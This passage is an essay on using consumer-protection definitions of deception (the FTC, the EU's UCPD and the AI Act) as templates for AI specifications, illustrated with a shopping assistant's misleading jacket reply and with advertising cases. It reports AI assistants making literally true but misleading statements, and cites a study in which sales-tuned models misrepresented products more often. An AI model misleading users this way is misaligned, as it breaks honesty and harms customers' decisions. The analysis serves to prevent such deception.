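# Legal definitions of deception and manipulation as templates for AI specifications

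## The legal tests and why AI developers might borrow them

Much of consumer protection law concerns deception and manipulation. It sets out tests for which messages unlawfully mislead a buyer and which kinds of pressure go beyond ordinary persuasion. Courts and agencies have spent decades applying these tests to advertisements, labels and sales talk. AI developers now face a similar problem when they write down how a system should behave, since a chatbot can mislead a customer as easily as a salesman can. They could borrow wording from the legal tests for their own requirements.

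### A true answer that misleads

Suppose an online shop runs an AI assistant, and a customer asks whether a jacket will keep her dry on a week's walk in Scotland. The assistant replies that the fabric is waterproof, that the jacket is the shop's best seller in outdoor wear, and that walkers give it 4.7 stars out of five. All of this is true, but the assistant also has the product sheet, which records that the manufacturer left the seams unsealed, so the jacket lets in water after an hour of steady rain. Suppose also that seven in ten customers who read the reply conclude that the jacket will keep them dry all week.

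A developer who had written "do not deceive" into an assistant's requirements would not know whether a true but misleading reply had broken them. If the words mean "state nothing false", the reply passes. If they mean "do not try to mislead", somebody has to find out what the assistant was trying to do, or whether a language model tries to do anything. If they mean "leave nobody with a false belief", the reply fails, but so does nearly every other reply, because some reader will misunderstand it.

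The choice of reading matters in practice. *Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical paper on strategic communication, models a sender who faces separate penalties for lying (departing from the message that the shared language prescribes) and for deception (leaving the receiver with false beliefs). A higher penalty for lying makes the sender slant the message less, but the receiver's belief becomes less precise. Raising the penalty for deception makes the message more informative but its slant more predictable. The result concerns an idealised sender, not an actual chatbot, but it gives a developer some reason to expect different behaviour from penalising false sentences than from penalising false beliefs.

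The jacket example is plausible. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead, and one of its examples is an AI assistant's remark that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of its high risks. Pressure to sell can add to the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated customers, then had a larger model check each pitch against the product description. The share of pitches with misrepresentations rose by between 6% and 57%, depending on the model and the training method. The shares stayed low (the 57% rise was from 0.91% to 1.43%), but this kind of check is best at catching outright contradictions and could miss a reply like the one about the jacket, which contradicts nothing on the product sheet.

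### What a specification needs

A specification is a written statement of required or forbidden behaviour that developers can use to train, test or check an AI system. "Do not deceive" is a start, but a tester cannot apply it until the developer decides what to observe, such as the text of the reply, what readers believed afterwards or what they bought. The developer also has to specify the audience, because a panel of experienced walkers would ask about the seams and a panel of beginners would not. Finally, the developer has to set a threshold. Seven misled customers in ten may be too many, but the developer also has to decide whether three in ten or one in fifty is acceptable.

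It also needs someone to decide, which is difficult because people often disagree. When Liang and colleagues had people judge AI answers for paltering and three related faults (empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims), agreement between raters was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed. So the clear cases are manageable, but when raters barely agree, their majority verdict is a weak target for training a system, whether a person or an AI delivers it.

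Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing such a requirement. A rule states in advance exactly what is required, like a speed limit, while a standard, like "drive reasonably", leaves that to whoever judges the case. A rule for the shopping assistant might be "when you recommend a waterproof garment, state whether its seams are sealed". Anyone can check that in seconds, but it doesn't cover tents. "Give no answer that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer" is a standard. It covers tents, suitcases and mattresses, but two careful testers may disagree about whether the same reply meets it.

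### Three legal texts

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans commercial conduct that is deceptive or unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and in an October 1983 letter to a congressional committee (the 1983 Deception Statement), the FTC (1983) drew a three-part test for deception from decided cases. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer, though the agency need not prove that it actually deceived anybody. Second, the agency judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group that the seller targets. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the states have similar statutes. The letter is enforcement policy rather than legislation, and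 two commissioners dissented from it, but the test is still in use. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July 2026, restates the test and makes explicit that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

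Europe's counterpart is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which covers what traders do towards consumers before, during and after a sale. Its general clause prohibits a practice that falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care one may reasonably expect of a trader) and that materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. More specific articles deal with misleading and aggressive practices. A practice can mislead "even if the information is factually correct", or by leaving out material information. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. In both cases the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is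 one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product, or to use a contractual right. The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, with 31 entries in the original text. National courts and authorities enforce the directive, and each member state must let competitors and others with a legitimate interest sue or complain. The directive remains in force, and its consolidated version of September 2026 includes digital services and digital content in its definition of products. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the European Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive.

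The UCPD combines rules and standards. Its preamble gives legal certainty as the reason for the blacklist, and only blacklisted practices are unfair without a case-by-case assessment. The average consumer standard, by contrast, is "not a statistical test", and national courts and authorities must use their own judgment to determine how the typical consumer would react. A survey showing that seven in ten customers misread the reply about the jacket would therefore be evidence but would not settle the question. Applying the blacklist can also require judgment. Under its entry on bait advertising, someone must decide whether the trader had "reasonable grounds" to expect a shortage and what quantity would have been reasonable to stock.

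The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems themselves, whether or not anyone is selling anything. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Article 5(1)(a) bans the marketing or use of a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with similar conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm. All the conditions must hold, and the Future of Privacy Forum's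 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which goes through the Commission's guidelines on these bans, calls the threshold high. Mere discomfort probably does not reach it, but serious physical harm might.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page on Article 5 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording on manipulation. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, and the same amendments gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Act applies alongside consumer law, so a shop selling jackets in the EU has to comply with both.

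Fraud law requires a guilty state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter. This can be knowledge that the statement is false, an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* explains that modern consumer statutes do not require proof of fraudulent intent.

| Element | Section 5 and the 1983 Deception Statement | UCPD | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) |
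|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Representation, omission or practice likely to mislead | False or misleading information, material omission, or undue pressure | (a) Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique; (b) exploitation of a vulnerability |
| Audience | Reasonable consumer, or reasonable member of the target group | Average consumer, or average member of a targeted or foreseeably vulnerable group | (a) Any person or group; (b) people vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation |
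| Effect | Likely to affect conduct or choice | Likely to cause a transactional decision not otherwise taken | Materially distorted behaviour; under (a), also a decision not otherwise taken |
| State of mind | Not an element, though intent can help to prove the claim's meaning or materiality | Authorities can stop a practice without proof of intent or negligence | Objective or effect; on the Commission's reading, no intent needed |
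| Harm | Follows from materiality | No proof of actual loss needed to stop a practice | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

### Attraction and doubt

These tests appeal to developers because they already contain most of what "do not deceive" lacks. Each test names an audience, sets a threshold of sorts ("likely", "material"), and has an institution behind it that decides. The tests have also been shaped by long use. The rulings that the FTC drew on in 1983 go back at least to the early 1960s and concern encyclopedias, toys, diet products and television antennas. In each of them, somebody had a commercial interest in arguing that the message was fine. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, goes back further, to Roman and English law. It finds that the basic premises have stayed constant because the problem of sellers overriding buyers' autonomy by deception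 or coercion has not changed.

EU legislators have already borrowed from consumer law for AI. The UCPD defines material distortion as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, thereby causing them to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act uses almost the same words, but it drops the requirement that the decision be transactional and adds a requirement of significant harm. A developer who borrows a legal test for a specification is doing something similar on a smaller scale, which is much narrower than the proposals to align AI systems with the law as a whole.

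The consumer tests may not fit chatbots well, because they were written for traders. The UCPD applies only to conduct directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product, and the 1983 Deception Statement defines materiality by the consumer's choice of, or conduct towards, a product. These tests suit a chatbot's answer about a jacket someone might buy. But people also ask chatbots about their symptoms, their tenancy agreements and the news, and a user who comes away with a false belief about a court ruling may not have bought or decided anything. For such answers, a developer would have to find a substitute for the transactional decision, and would lose some of the benefit of the case law.

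The tests also serve mainly to judge conduct after the event. An authority examining an advertisement usually has the finished text, the market it ran in and perhaps a survey of buyers, while a developer has to decide before release about replies that do not exist yet. However, the UCPD lets courts prohibit an imminent practice, and the AI Act's bans apply as soon as a provider puts a system on the market. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) even presents the likelihood, judged in advance, that a user will be deceived as the key standard for developers, whatever the designer's intent. But that advice concerns app interfaces, where a designer can test the same screen on a sample of users. An assistant composes a new reply for each customer, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that the average consumer may be a poor benchmark once an AI system tailors its messages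 to the individual.

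## What was conveyed: overall impression, implied claims and omissions

Before an agency or a court can decide whether a message misleads, it has to establish what the message conveyed. This is easy if a seller advertises 30 miles to the gallon for a car that does 10. It is harder if the seller calls the car the "Miser", films it passing one petrol station after another and describes it as inexpensive to run. The second advertisement contains no figure to check, but viewers come away with much the same false idea. Both are invented examples from *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992), a ruling on cheese advertising by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The first advertisement makes an express claim, while the second makes an implied claim, which the audience infers from a message that does not state it.

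American agencies and courts identify implied claims by looking at the net impression, which is the message an audience takes from a communication as a whole. One court, quoted in the FTC's 1983 Deception Statement, described this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

### From words to claims

The words of an express claim settle its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC starts by examining the message itself. Its 1983 Deception Statement says it considers the entire document, the placement of phrases next to each other, the nature of the claim and the nature of the transaction. The notes cite older cases, including one in which many advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that its superiority had been proved, although most never used the word "established". The Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that recommended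 the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. Neither phrase states that killing germs cures a cold, but the FTC found that together they conveyed it. The nature of the claim mattered in a case about Firestone tyres, where the agency demanded "scrupulous accuracy" because the claim concerned safety. In all these cases the agency also had other evidence, sometimes including surveys, so they don't show how well it would have interpreted the messages by reading alone.

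If the message alone does not show that a claim was implied, the FTC requires outside evidence. This can be a survey, a copy test (researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they understood), consumer testimony or expert opinion. In 1976 the agency dismissed a complaint because its own staff had supplied no such evidence. The staff alleged that buyers took unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska for the handiwork of native Alaskans. The commissioners looked at the goods and would not infer this from their appearance. They added that the proof did not have to be elaborate, but that some evidence of what buyers assumed was necessary.

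One message can also carry several meanings. If reasonable consumers take two meanings from an advertisement and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate.

### Kraft's cheese slices

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with a national campaign about the five ounces of milk that go into each Kraft Single. In one television advertisement, a mother admits that she thought of skimping on her daughter. She says imitation slices "use hardly any milk" but Kraft "has five ounces per slice", so her daughter's bones get the calcium they need. As she speaks, milk fills a glass to the five-ounce mark. In a second advertisement, children pose for a class photograph while an announcer says that half of American schoolchildren get too little calcium.

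The FTC charged Kraft with implying that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it contained more calcium than most imitation slices. The Seventh Circuit called two facts critical: Kraft used five ounces of milk per slice but lost about 30% of the calcium in processing, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false if it had made them, so the parties argued about whether the advertisements conveyed them and whether buyers would care.

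The commissioners found both claims in the first advertisement by examining it themselves. For the comparison with milk, they cited the word "has", the repeated figure of five ounces, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and the filling glass. For the comparison with imitation slices, they cited "hardly any", "but", and a nearly empty glass followed by a full one. They found only the milk claim in the class photograph advertisement, because it never mentioned imitation slices. The administrative law judge, who hears such cases first, had found both claims in that advertisement.

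Kraft argued that the FTC should have to produce outside evidence for every implied claim. It said that people read an advertisement in light of their background and what they already know about the product, which five commissioners cannot reproduce, and that the commissioners already knew from the complaint which meanings to look for. Kraft also pointed out that courts generally require such evidence in private suits over deceptive advertising. In its own survey, only an insignificant percentage of respondents noticed the alleged claims. Kraft warned that if advertisers could not predict how the FTC would read a true statement, they would give up factual comparisons and make vague "feel good" advertisements instead.

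The court rejected this argument, holding that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis as long as the implied claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the FTC may not search for the barely discernible ones. Kraft's implied claims were clear enough to meet this standard. Its sentences were literally true, but that did not help its case, because the average consumer is unlikely to know how much calcium is lost in processing.

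The ruling is weaker evidence about how viewers understood the advertisements than it may seem. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings. It decided that the law required no survey, so it did not examine Kraft's. The FTC had examined Kraft's evidence after reaching its own view, and considered some of it unsound. The court accepted that there was a compelling policy argument for requiring outside evidence. Judge Manion, who agreed with the result, worried that a survey done before a campaign would be useless if the agency could ignore it. He wanted the FTC to develop a survey method that advertisers could use to check their own advertisements, which is close to what an AI developer needs.

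### Implying that science has proved it

Kraft's advertisements implied something false about a product, whereas those in the D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) implied something false about the evidence. POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements and cited medical studies in its advertising. The FTC distinguishes an efficacy claim, that a product works, from an establishment claim, that science has shown that it works. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an efficacy claim and, for an establishment claim, whatever evidence would satisfy the relevant scientists. In POM's case, the FTC found that both kinds of claim required at least one randomised controlled trial because the advertisements concerned the treatment and prevention of disease.

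The studies POM cited were real. In one, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice daily for a year, and a measure of plaque in their arteries fell by up to 30%. It rose by 9% in nine patients who drank none. Two later trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no statistically significant difference between juice and a placebo. POM advertised the 30% figure in newspapers and magazines in 2008 and 2009 without mentioning either trial, although both had finished by 2006.

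POM similarly advertised only the more favorable of two results from a study of erectile dysfunction. On a single unvalidated question, 47% of the men reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with the placebo, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On the validated questionnaire, the difference was far from significant.

The commissioners found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items conveyed that its products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of disease, and that 34 of these also conveyed that the benefits were clinically proven. They based this on how POM connected study results to particular diseases, its use of medical symbols and references to journals, and its boasts about spending tens of millions of dollars on research. The agency's administrative law judge had found such claims in only 19 items, so the count depended heavily on who in the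 agency read them.

POM objected that the FTC was treating every accurate reference to research as a claim of clinical proof. The court disagreed because these advertisements presented the results as convincing evidence, which went beyond describing specific research in enough detail for consumers to judge it. An AI assistant could easily make the same mistake with a medical question. It might summarise the ten-patient study correctly, give the right journal and percentage, and still leave the user believing that pomegranate juice clears arteries.

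### Half-truths and silence

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a needed qualification, as POM's 30% claim does. A pure omission is silence that doesn't make any statement misleading. In note 4 of its 1983 Deception Statement, the FTC treats an omission as misleading when the missing information was needed to keep a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from misleading. But "not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers".

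Under the FTC's policy statement on food advertising, a true claim can still mislead. "One-third less fat than Brand X" may be true of a cracker with 2 grams of fat when the rival has 3, but it can suggest a difference of more than one gram. Stating both amounts solves the problem. A truthful claim that a food is low in saturated fat and cholesterol, and therefore suits a diet to reduce the risk of heart disease, is deceptive if the food contains enough salt to raise the risk of high blood pressure. An advertiser that links calcium to a lower risk of osteoporosis has to mention other factors that affect the disease only if consumers would otherwise be misled about how much diet matters.

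The circumstances of a sale can imply a claim even if the seller says nothing. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who knows otherwise and keeps quiet creates a false impression. The FTC applied similar reasoning to a dealer in late-model used cars. If the dealer asks close to the list price, some buyers will assume that the car hasn't been used in a way that would substantially reduce its value, so the dealer must disclose any such use. But silence is not deceptive when the circumstances give it no particular meaning.

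An omission that is not deceptive may still be unlawful because it is unfair. For example, the FTC requires advertisers of insulation to disclose a standard measure of how well it insulates. The FTC based the general requirement on unfairness rather than deception, because buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly without a standard test.

The EU's UCPD goes further towards a duty to inform. Article 6 bans factually correct information that deceives, which covers most half-truths. Article 7 covers leaving out material information, and also hiding it or providing it unclearly or too late. The omission does not have to make another statement misleading, but it must still be likely to change a consumer's transactional decision.

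A developer should therefore write two separate requirements. The first would require the assistant to add whatever its answer needs to avoid misleading. The second would list facts that it must volunteer in any case, such as the total price or a safety warning. A single rule such as "do not omit important information" could lead the assistant to recite the whole product sheet, and a tester could not tell a misleading answer from a merely short one. The answer about the jacket breaks the first requirement, because "waterproof" needed a qualification about the seams.

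### Fine print and disclaimers

Sellers often try to correct a half-truth by putting the qualification elsewhere. According to the FTC's 1983 Deception Statement, this may fail because many reasonable people read only the headline, or because the seller draws attention away from the qualification. In one case, car buyers signed contracts stating that they did not need credit life insurance to get a loan, but some salespeople persuaded them to ignore that statement. A seller who uses deception to make the first contact may also break the law, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

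Kraft twice tried to correct its campaign. In January 1986 it changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and in March 1987 it added small text stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The administrative law judge found these changes confusing and inconspicuous. The Seventh Circuit suggested that Kraft state in the advertisement itself that a slice has the calcium equivalent of 3.5 ounces of milk. This would be more useful because it replaces the false belief with the right number, while "made from" relies on the viewer noticing a change of verb.

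POM's words "promising", "initial" and "preliminary" had the same problem. The commissioners thought that these adjectives did little to qualify the claims when the rest of the advertisement described the results in entirely positive terms. "Promising" even made the studies sound better. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FTC might have reached a different result if POM had stated that the evidence was inconclusive. If a developer trains a chatbot to hedge, phrases such as "early research suggests" may reassure a tester without changing what the reader believes.

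Fine print can adequately qualify a claim when the qualification is minor or when people will certainly read it. In a case against Litton, the company had advertised a survey of independent service technicians, and a small-print note disclosed that the survey covered only "Litton authorized" agencies. The FTC found that this note did not correct the headline. It accepted another small-print note, "Litton and one other brand", because that qualification had only limited relevance. In a case about a contest, the text below a possibly misleading headline did correct it, since nobody could enter without reading the text.

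The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained in the press release *The labelling of a foodstuff must not mislead the consumer* (2015) that even a correct and comprehensive list of ingredients may fail to correct a false impression created by the rest of the label. A German consumer organisation had sued Teekanne over a fruit tea whose name translates as "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure". Heuking's *ECJ list of ingredients does not neutralize misleading packaging* describes packaging that showed raspberries and vanilla blossoms and advertised natural ingredients. The tea contained nothing from either plant, although the list of ingredients on the back was accurate.

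Osborne Clarke reports that the court assumed shoppers who care about a product's composition read the ingredients first. Even so, accurate information on the packet did not guarantee that the label was lawful. The case concerned an older directive on food labelling, not the UCPD. According to Mondaq's *ECJ Rules On Misleading Labelling Of Foodstuffs*, a later regulation has replaced that directive but contains corresponding provisions. By the same reasoning, a link to the product sheet or a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is unlikely to excuse a misleading answer.

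### Advertising that looks like something else

Readers also form a belief about who is speaking and why. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) explains that people usually give a message more or less weight depending on its source. An advertisement can therefore deceive by looking like independent journalism. The FTC took this position in the 1960s about a newspaper column that described local restaurants, their chefs and their prices in the style of a feature article. It recommended labeling such columns "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type, but warned that some imitate articles so exactly that the label becomes meaningless.

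Later sellers were more inventive. A bookseller mailed advertisements that looked like reviews torn out of a magazine, with a ripped left edge, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. Each came with a small, apparently handwritten note that addressed the recipient by first name and ended "Try this. It works! J." More recently, the FTC has challenged websites that imitated news reports about weight-loss pills. It alleged that one group of sites was deceptive even though they carried the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

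The FTC applies the same principle to search engines. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so a company that sells higher rankings must disclose this clearly. Customers may well expect the same of a shopping assistant. If it recommended the jacket because the manufacturer had paid, the customer would be wrong about the reason for the recommendation, even if everything the assistant said about the fabric were true.

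### Opinions and puffery

Some statements are too vague or too personal to count as factual claims. The FTC generally does not pursue claims about how a product tastes, feels, looks or smells, or correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It also does not pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

These exceptions are narrower than they sound. A seller can still be liable for a stated opinion if nobody honestly holds it, if the seller misrepresents its basis or the holder's qualifications, or if the audience reasonably takes it as fact. The FTC generally treats expert opinions as factual claims because people are entitled to rely on them. Whether a claim counts as puffery also depends on context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely,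 but found that, alongside the company's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase made the antenna seem better than its rivals.

The basis for an opinion is the most useful part of this for an AI specification, because a tester can check it against the documents the assistant had. Nobody knows how to check whether a language model honestly holds the opinion. Suppose the assistant writes "I think this is a great jacket for Scotland". Many customers would assume that the recommendation rests on the jacket's performance in rain, but the product sheet supports the opposite conclusion. "Great for Scotland" probably isn't puffery when the customer has asked about Scottish rain, though "You'll love it" probably is.

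### Checking meanings as well as sentences

Since a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would pass the reply about the jacket, a checker that followed the legal tests would also need a set of meanings that readers take from the whole reply, read together with the question it answers. For the jacket, the set might look like this:

| What a customer may understand | What conveys it | Result of the check |
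|---|---|---|
| The fabric is waterproof | The assistant states it | True |
| The jacket will keep me dry all week | "Waterproof" comes in reply to a question about staying dry | False, because the seams let in water after an hour |
| The shop knows of no problem in heavy rain | The assistant recommends the jacket without a caveat | False, because the product sheet records the unsealed seams |
| Walkers have found that it keeps them dry | The 4.7-star rating follows the remark about waterproof fabric | Unknown until somebody reads what the reviewers rated |

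Filling in the left-hand column is the difficult part. A trained reader, or another AI system, could do it by applying the factors in the FTC's 1983 Deception Statement, as the commissioners did with Kraft. This is quick, but the disagreements over Kraft's class photograph and POM's promotional items show that careful readers can produce different sets of claims. The alternative is to ask a sample of customers what they now believe about the jacket, preferably in their own words, because the FTC faulted one of Kraft's surveys for giving people too few answers to choose from.

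Kraft's complaint about the commissioners suggests another precaution. Someone who already knows that the seams leak will probably spot the misleading implication at once, and may overestimate how many customers would draw it. The people who list the meanings should therefore see only what the customer saw, and others can then compare the list with the product sheet.

The developer also has to repeat the exercise after changing the reply. If the assistant mentions the unsealed seams at the end of six enthusiastic paragraphs, a sentence checker will record the caveat, but customers may still expect to stay dry. The developer needs to know whether the second row of the table has changed, and can find out only by asking readers again or by using a method that reliably predicts their answers.

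No list of the meanings a text conveys will be complete, since some reader can always find one more. A checker working by reading alone could include only meanings that are, in the Seventh Circuit's phrase, "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement." Any less clear meaning would count against the assistant only with evidence from readers.

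## Whose understanding counts: the reasonable and the average consumer

Evidence of how readers understood a message does little to settle whether it is deceptive until somebody decides which readers count, because someone always misunderstands. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, illustrate this with "Mary had a little lamb", which a few listeners would take to mean that Mary had a little plan. If one such listener were enough to make a message deceptive, every message would be deceptive. A shopping assistant trained to satisfy the most credulous customer would add so many explanations to "the fabric is waterproof" that ordinary customers would stop reading.

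Choosing an expert as the reader causes the opposite problem. Someone who designs rainwear knows that a jacket of waterproof fabric can leak at the seams, and would ask about them. By that standard, the reply about the jacket would not count as deceptive, and neither would most half-truths, because they mislead only people who don't know what is missing. American and European law both chose a reader somewhere in between, though not quite the same one.

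### Danish pastry and the 1983 change

In its 1963 decision in *Heinz W. Kirchner*, the FTC said that advertisers are not liable for every misconception "among the foolish or feeble-minded". A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American bakery can still sell it under that name. The name is not deceptive because the people it misleads are too few and too unlike the bakery's other customers.

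Before 1983, courts usually asked whether an advertisement had a "capacity or tendency to deceive". That year, a new FTC majority under chairman James Miller called this test "circular and therefore inadequate". It replaced the phrase with "likely to mislead" and specified that the consumer must be acting reasonably. The new standard seems harder for the agency to meet, since a message can have the capacity to deceive without being likely to deceive many people.

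The practical difference may have been small. In 1963 a federal appeals court had already interpreted "capacity or tendency" to mean a likelihood or fair probability that the reader will be misled. The FTC presented the reasonable consumer standard as a summary of its past decisions, including the Listerine case, where it had judged the claim as the "average listener" would. Preston and Richards expected the agency to keep measuring deceptiveness the same way.

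The two commissioners who dissented, Pertschuk and Bailey, had also opposed Miller the year before, when he wanted Congress to write a definition of deception into the FTC Act and they considered it unnecessary. In February 1984 they sent Congress their own analysis of the law, which kept the language of capacity and tendency.

The 1983 Deception Statement protects more people than the phrase "reasonable consumer" might suggest. If reasonable consumers can read a claim in several ways, one false reading is enough to make it deceptive, and the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. Under note 20, a practice is deceptive even if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", though the note gives no percentage.

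A reasonable consumer also doesn't have to be suspicious. In a case about half-empty packages, an FTC judge said that an "ordinary person with a common degree of familiarity with industrial civilization" expects the size of a package to bear some relation to the amount inside, and has no reason to think otherwise.

### How many people make a significant minority

Preston and Richards collected the percentages from FTC cases that included surveys. In 1952 the agency found that 9% of interviewees saw a false claim in the advertising for Imdrin, an aspirin-based arthritis remedy, and said this number alone would have been sufficient. In 1964 it acted on 14% in a case about inflated price tickets on Benrus watches. Firestone defended its claims about tyre safety with a survey in which 85% of people had not noticed the claims the FTC objected to. The Sixth Circuit replied that it would hardly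 overturn the agency's finding if the advertisement had misled the other 15%, or even 10%. But the FTC rejected another alleged meaning in the same case because only 1.4% of respondents had seen it.

These figures don't establish a threshold of, say, 10%. The shares in later cases were typically higher, including one above 60% in a case against Sun Oil. The figures also come from FTC proceedings, where courts defer to the agency, as the Seventh Circuit did in Kraft's case, so they don't show what a company would have to prove in a private suit against a competitor.

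The lowest figure cited, 5%, comes from a survey that did not show respondents the advertisement. Interviewers asked whether people would expect to pay more if they bought on credit, and 5% said no. The FTC pointed out that the advertisement could also deceive many of the other 95%.

The wording of a survey question can substantially change how many people appear to be misled. One case concerned a sweater labeled "Cashmora", with the words "No cashmere" in smaller print on the label. 12% of people mentioned cashmere when interviewers asked what they thought of the sweater, and 22% did when asked what it was made of. A developer who allowed a reply to mislead at most 15% of customers could therefore pass or fail the same reply by choosing between these questions.

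Advertisers objected more fundamentally that people misunderstand all kinds of communication, not only advertisements. The educational foundation of their trade association paid for a study by Jacob Jacoby and colleagues, who showed each of 2,700 shoppers in twelve malls two thirty-second television clips, taken from programmes as well as advertisements. The shoppers judged six statements about each clip true or false, and got 30% wrong. The researchers concluded that some rate of misunderstanding is natural. Preston and Richards point out that, on this view, an advertiser whose advertisement misled 40% of viewers would be responsible only for the ten percentage points above the natural rate, and Firestone would have escaped liability.

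The researchers were right that zero is an unfair target. But 30% is a poor figure to subtract, partly because it depends on the quiz. Someone who guesses at true-or-false statements gets about half of them wrong, whatever the clip shows. The figure is also an average over sixty clips, and an advertiser who could easily have written a clearer sentence shouldn't benefit because other people's television programmes confuse viewers.

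A better comparison is with a corrected version of the same message. Suppose a developer shows one group of customers the original reply about the jacket and a similar group a version that mentions the unsealed seams. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second expect to stay dry all week, the omission accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 20 points represent customers who might have misunderstood almost any reply.

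### Europe's average consumer

Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, traces the European benchmark to cases in which the Court of Justice weighed the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods. If a member state could ban an imported product whenever a careless shopper might misread the label, it could keep out much foreign competition. The Court therefore tended to prefer informing consumers to banning products, a preference that Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, date to a 1979 ruling.

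In 1998, in *Gut Springenheide*, the Court described the average consumer as reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. The EU legislature put this description into recital 18 of the UCPD in 2005, with an instruction to take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The recital refers to a notional, typical consumer, so the test is not statistical. Emiliou quotes a colleague who called the average consumer a legal fiction used to reduce varied situations to a common denominator.

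The average consumer standard has a lower limit. The European Commission's guidance on the directive excludes the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer", because protecting that person would be disproportionate and create an unjustified barrier to trade. Emiliou considers this minimum quite low.

The American test may still cover more cases. If one reader in six takes a false meaning from an advertisement, the FTC can treat those readers as a significant minority. A European court that looks at the typical consumer's reaction could find that this consumer understood the advertisement. Hinrichs and De Hert agree with the view that the Court of Justice is unreceptive to broad readings of what may mislead, and that the UCPD applies only when there is significant confusion. A developer who wants one specification for both markets would be safer with the American wording on this point.

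### A loan and an insurance policy

The most direct challenge to the average consumer standard came from Italy. Between January 2015 and July 2018, the lender Compass Banca offered people taking out personal loans insurance against events such as health problems, which were unrelated to the loan but could leave them unable to repay it. The insurance was optional, but customers received both offers together and signed both contracts at the same sitting. The Italian competition and market authority (AGCM) thought many customers believed they had to take both.

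The AGCM asked for seven days between the signatures, but Compass Banca rejected this as disproportionate. The bank agreed to let all customers cancel the insurance and recover the unused premiums. It also proposed to contact them after seven days to ask whether they still wanted the policy, and to pay the premium for that week. The AGCM considered these measures insufficient. In 2019 it held that the practice was aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million, stressing that people who apply for loans usually need money quickly. The bank lost in a regional court and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice in October 2022.

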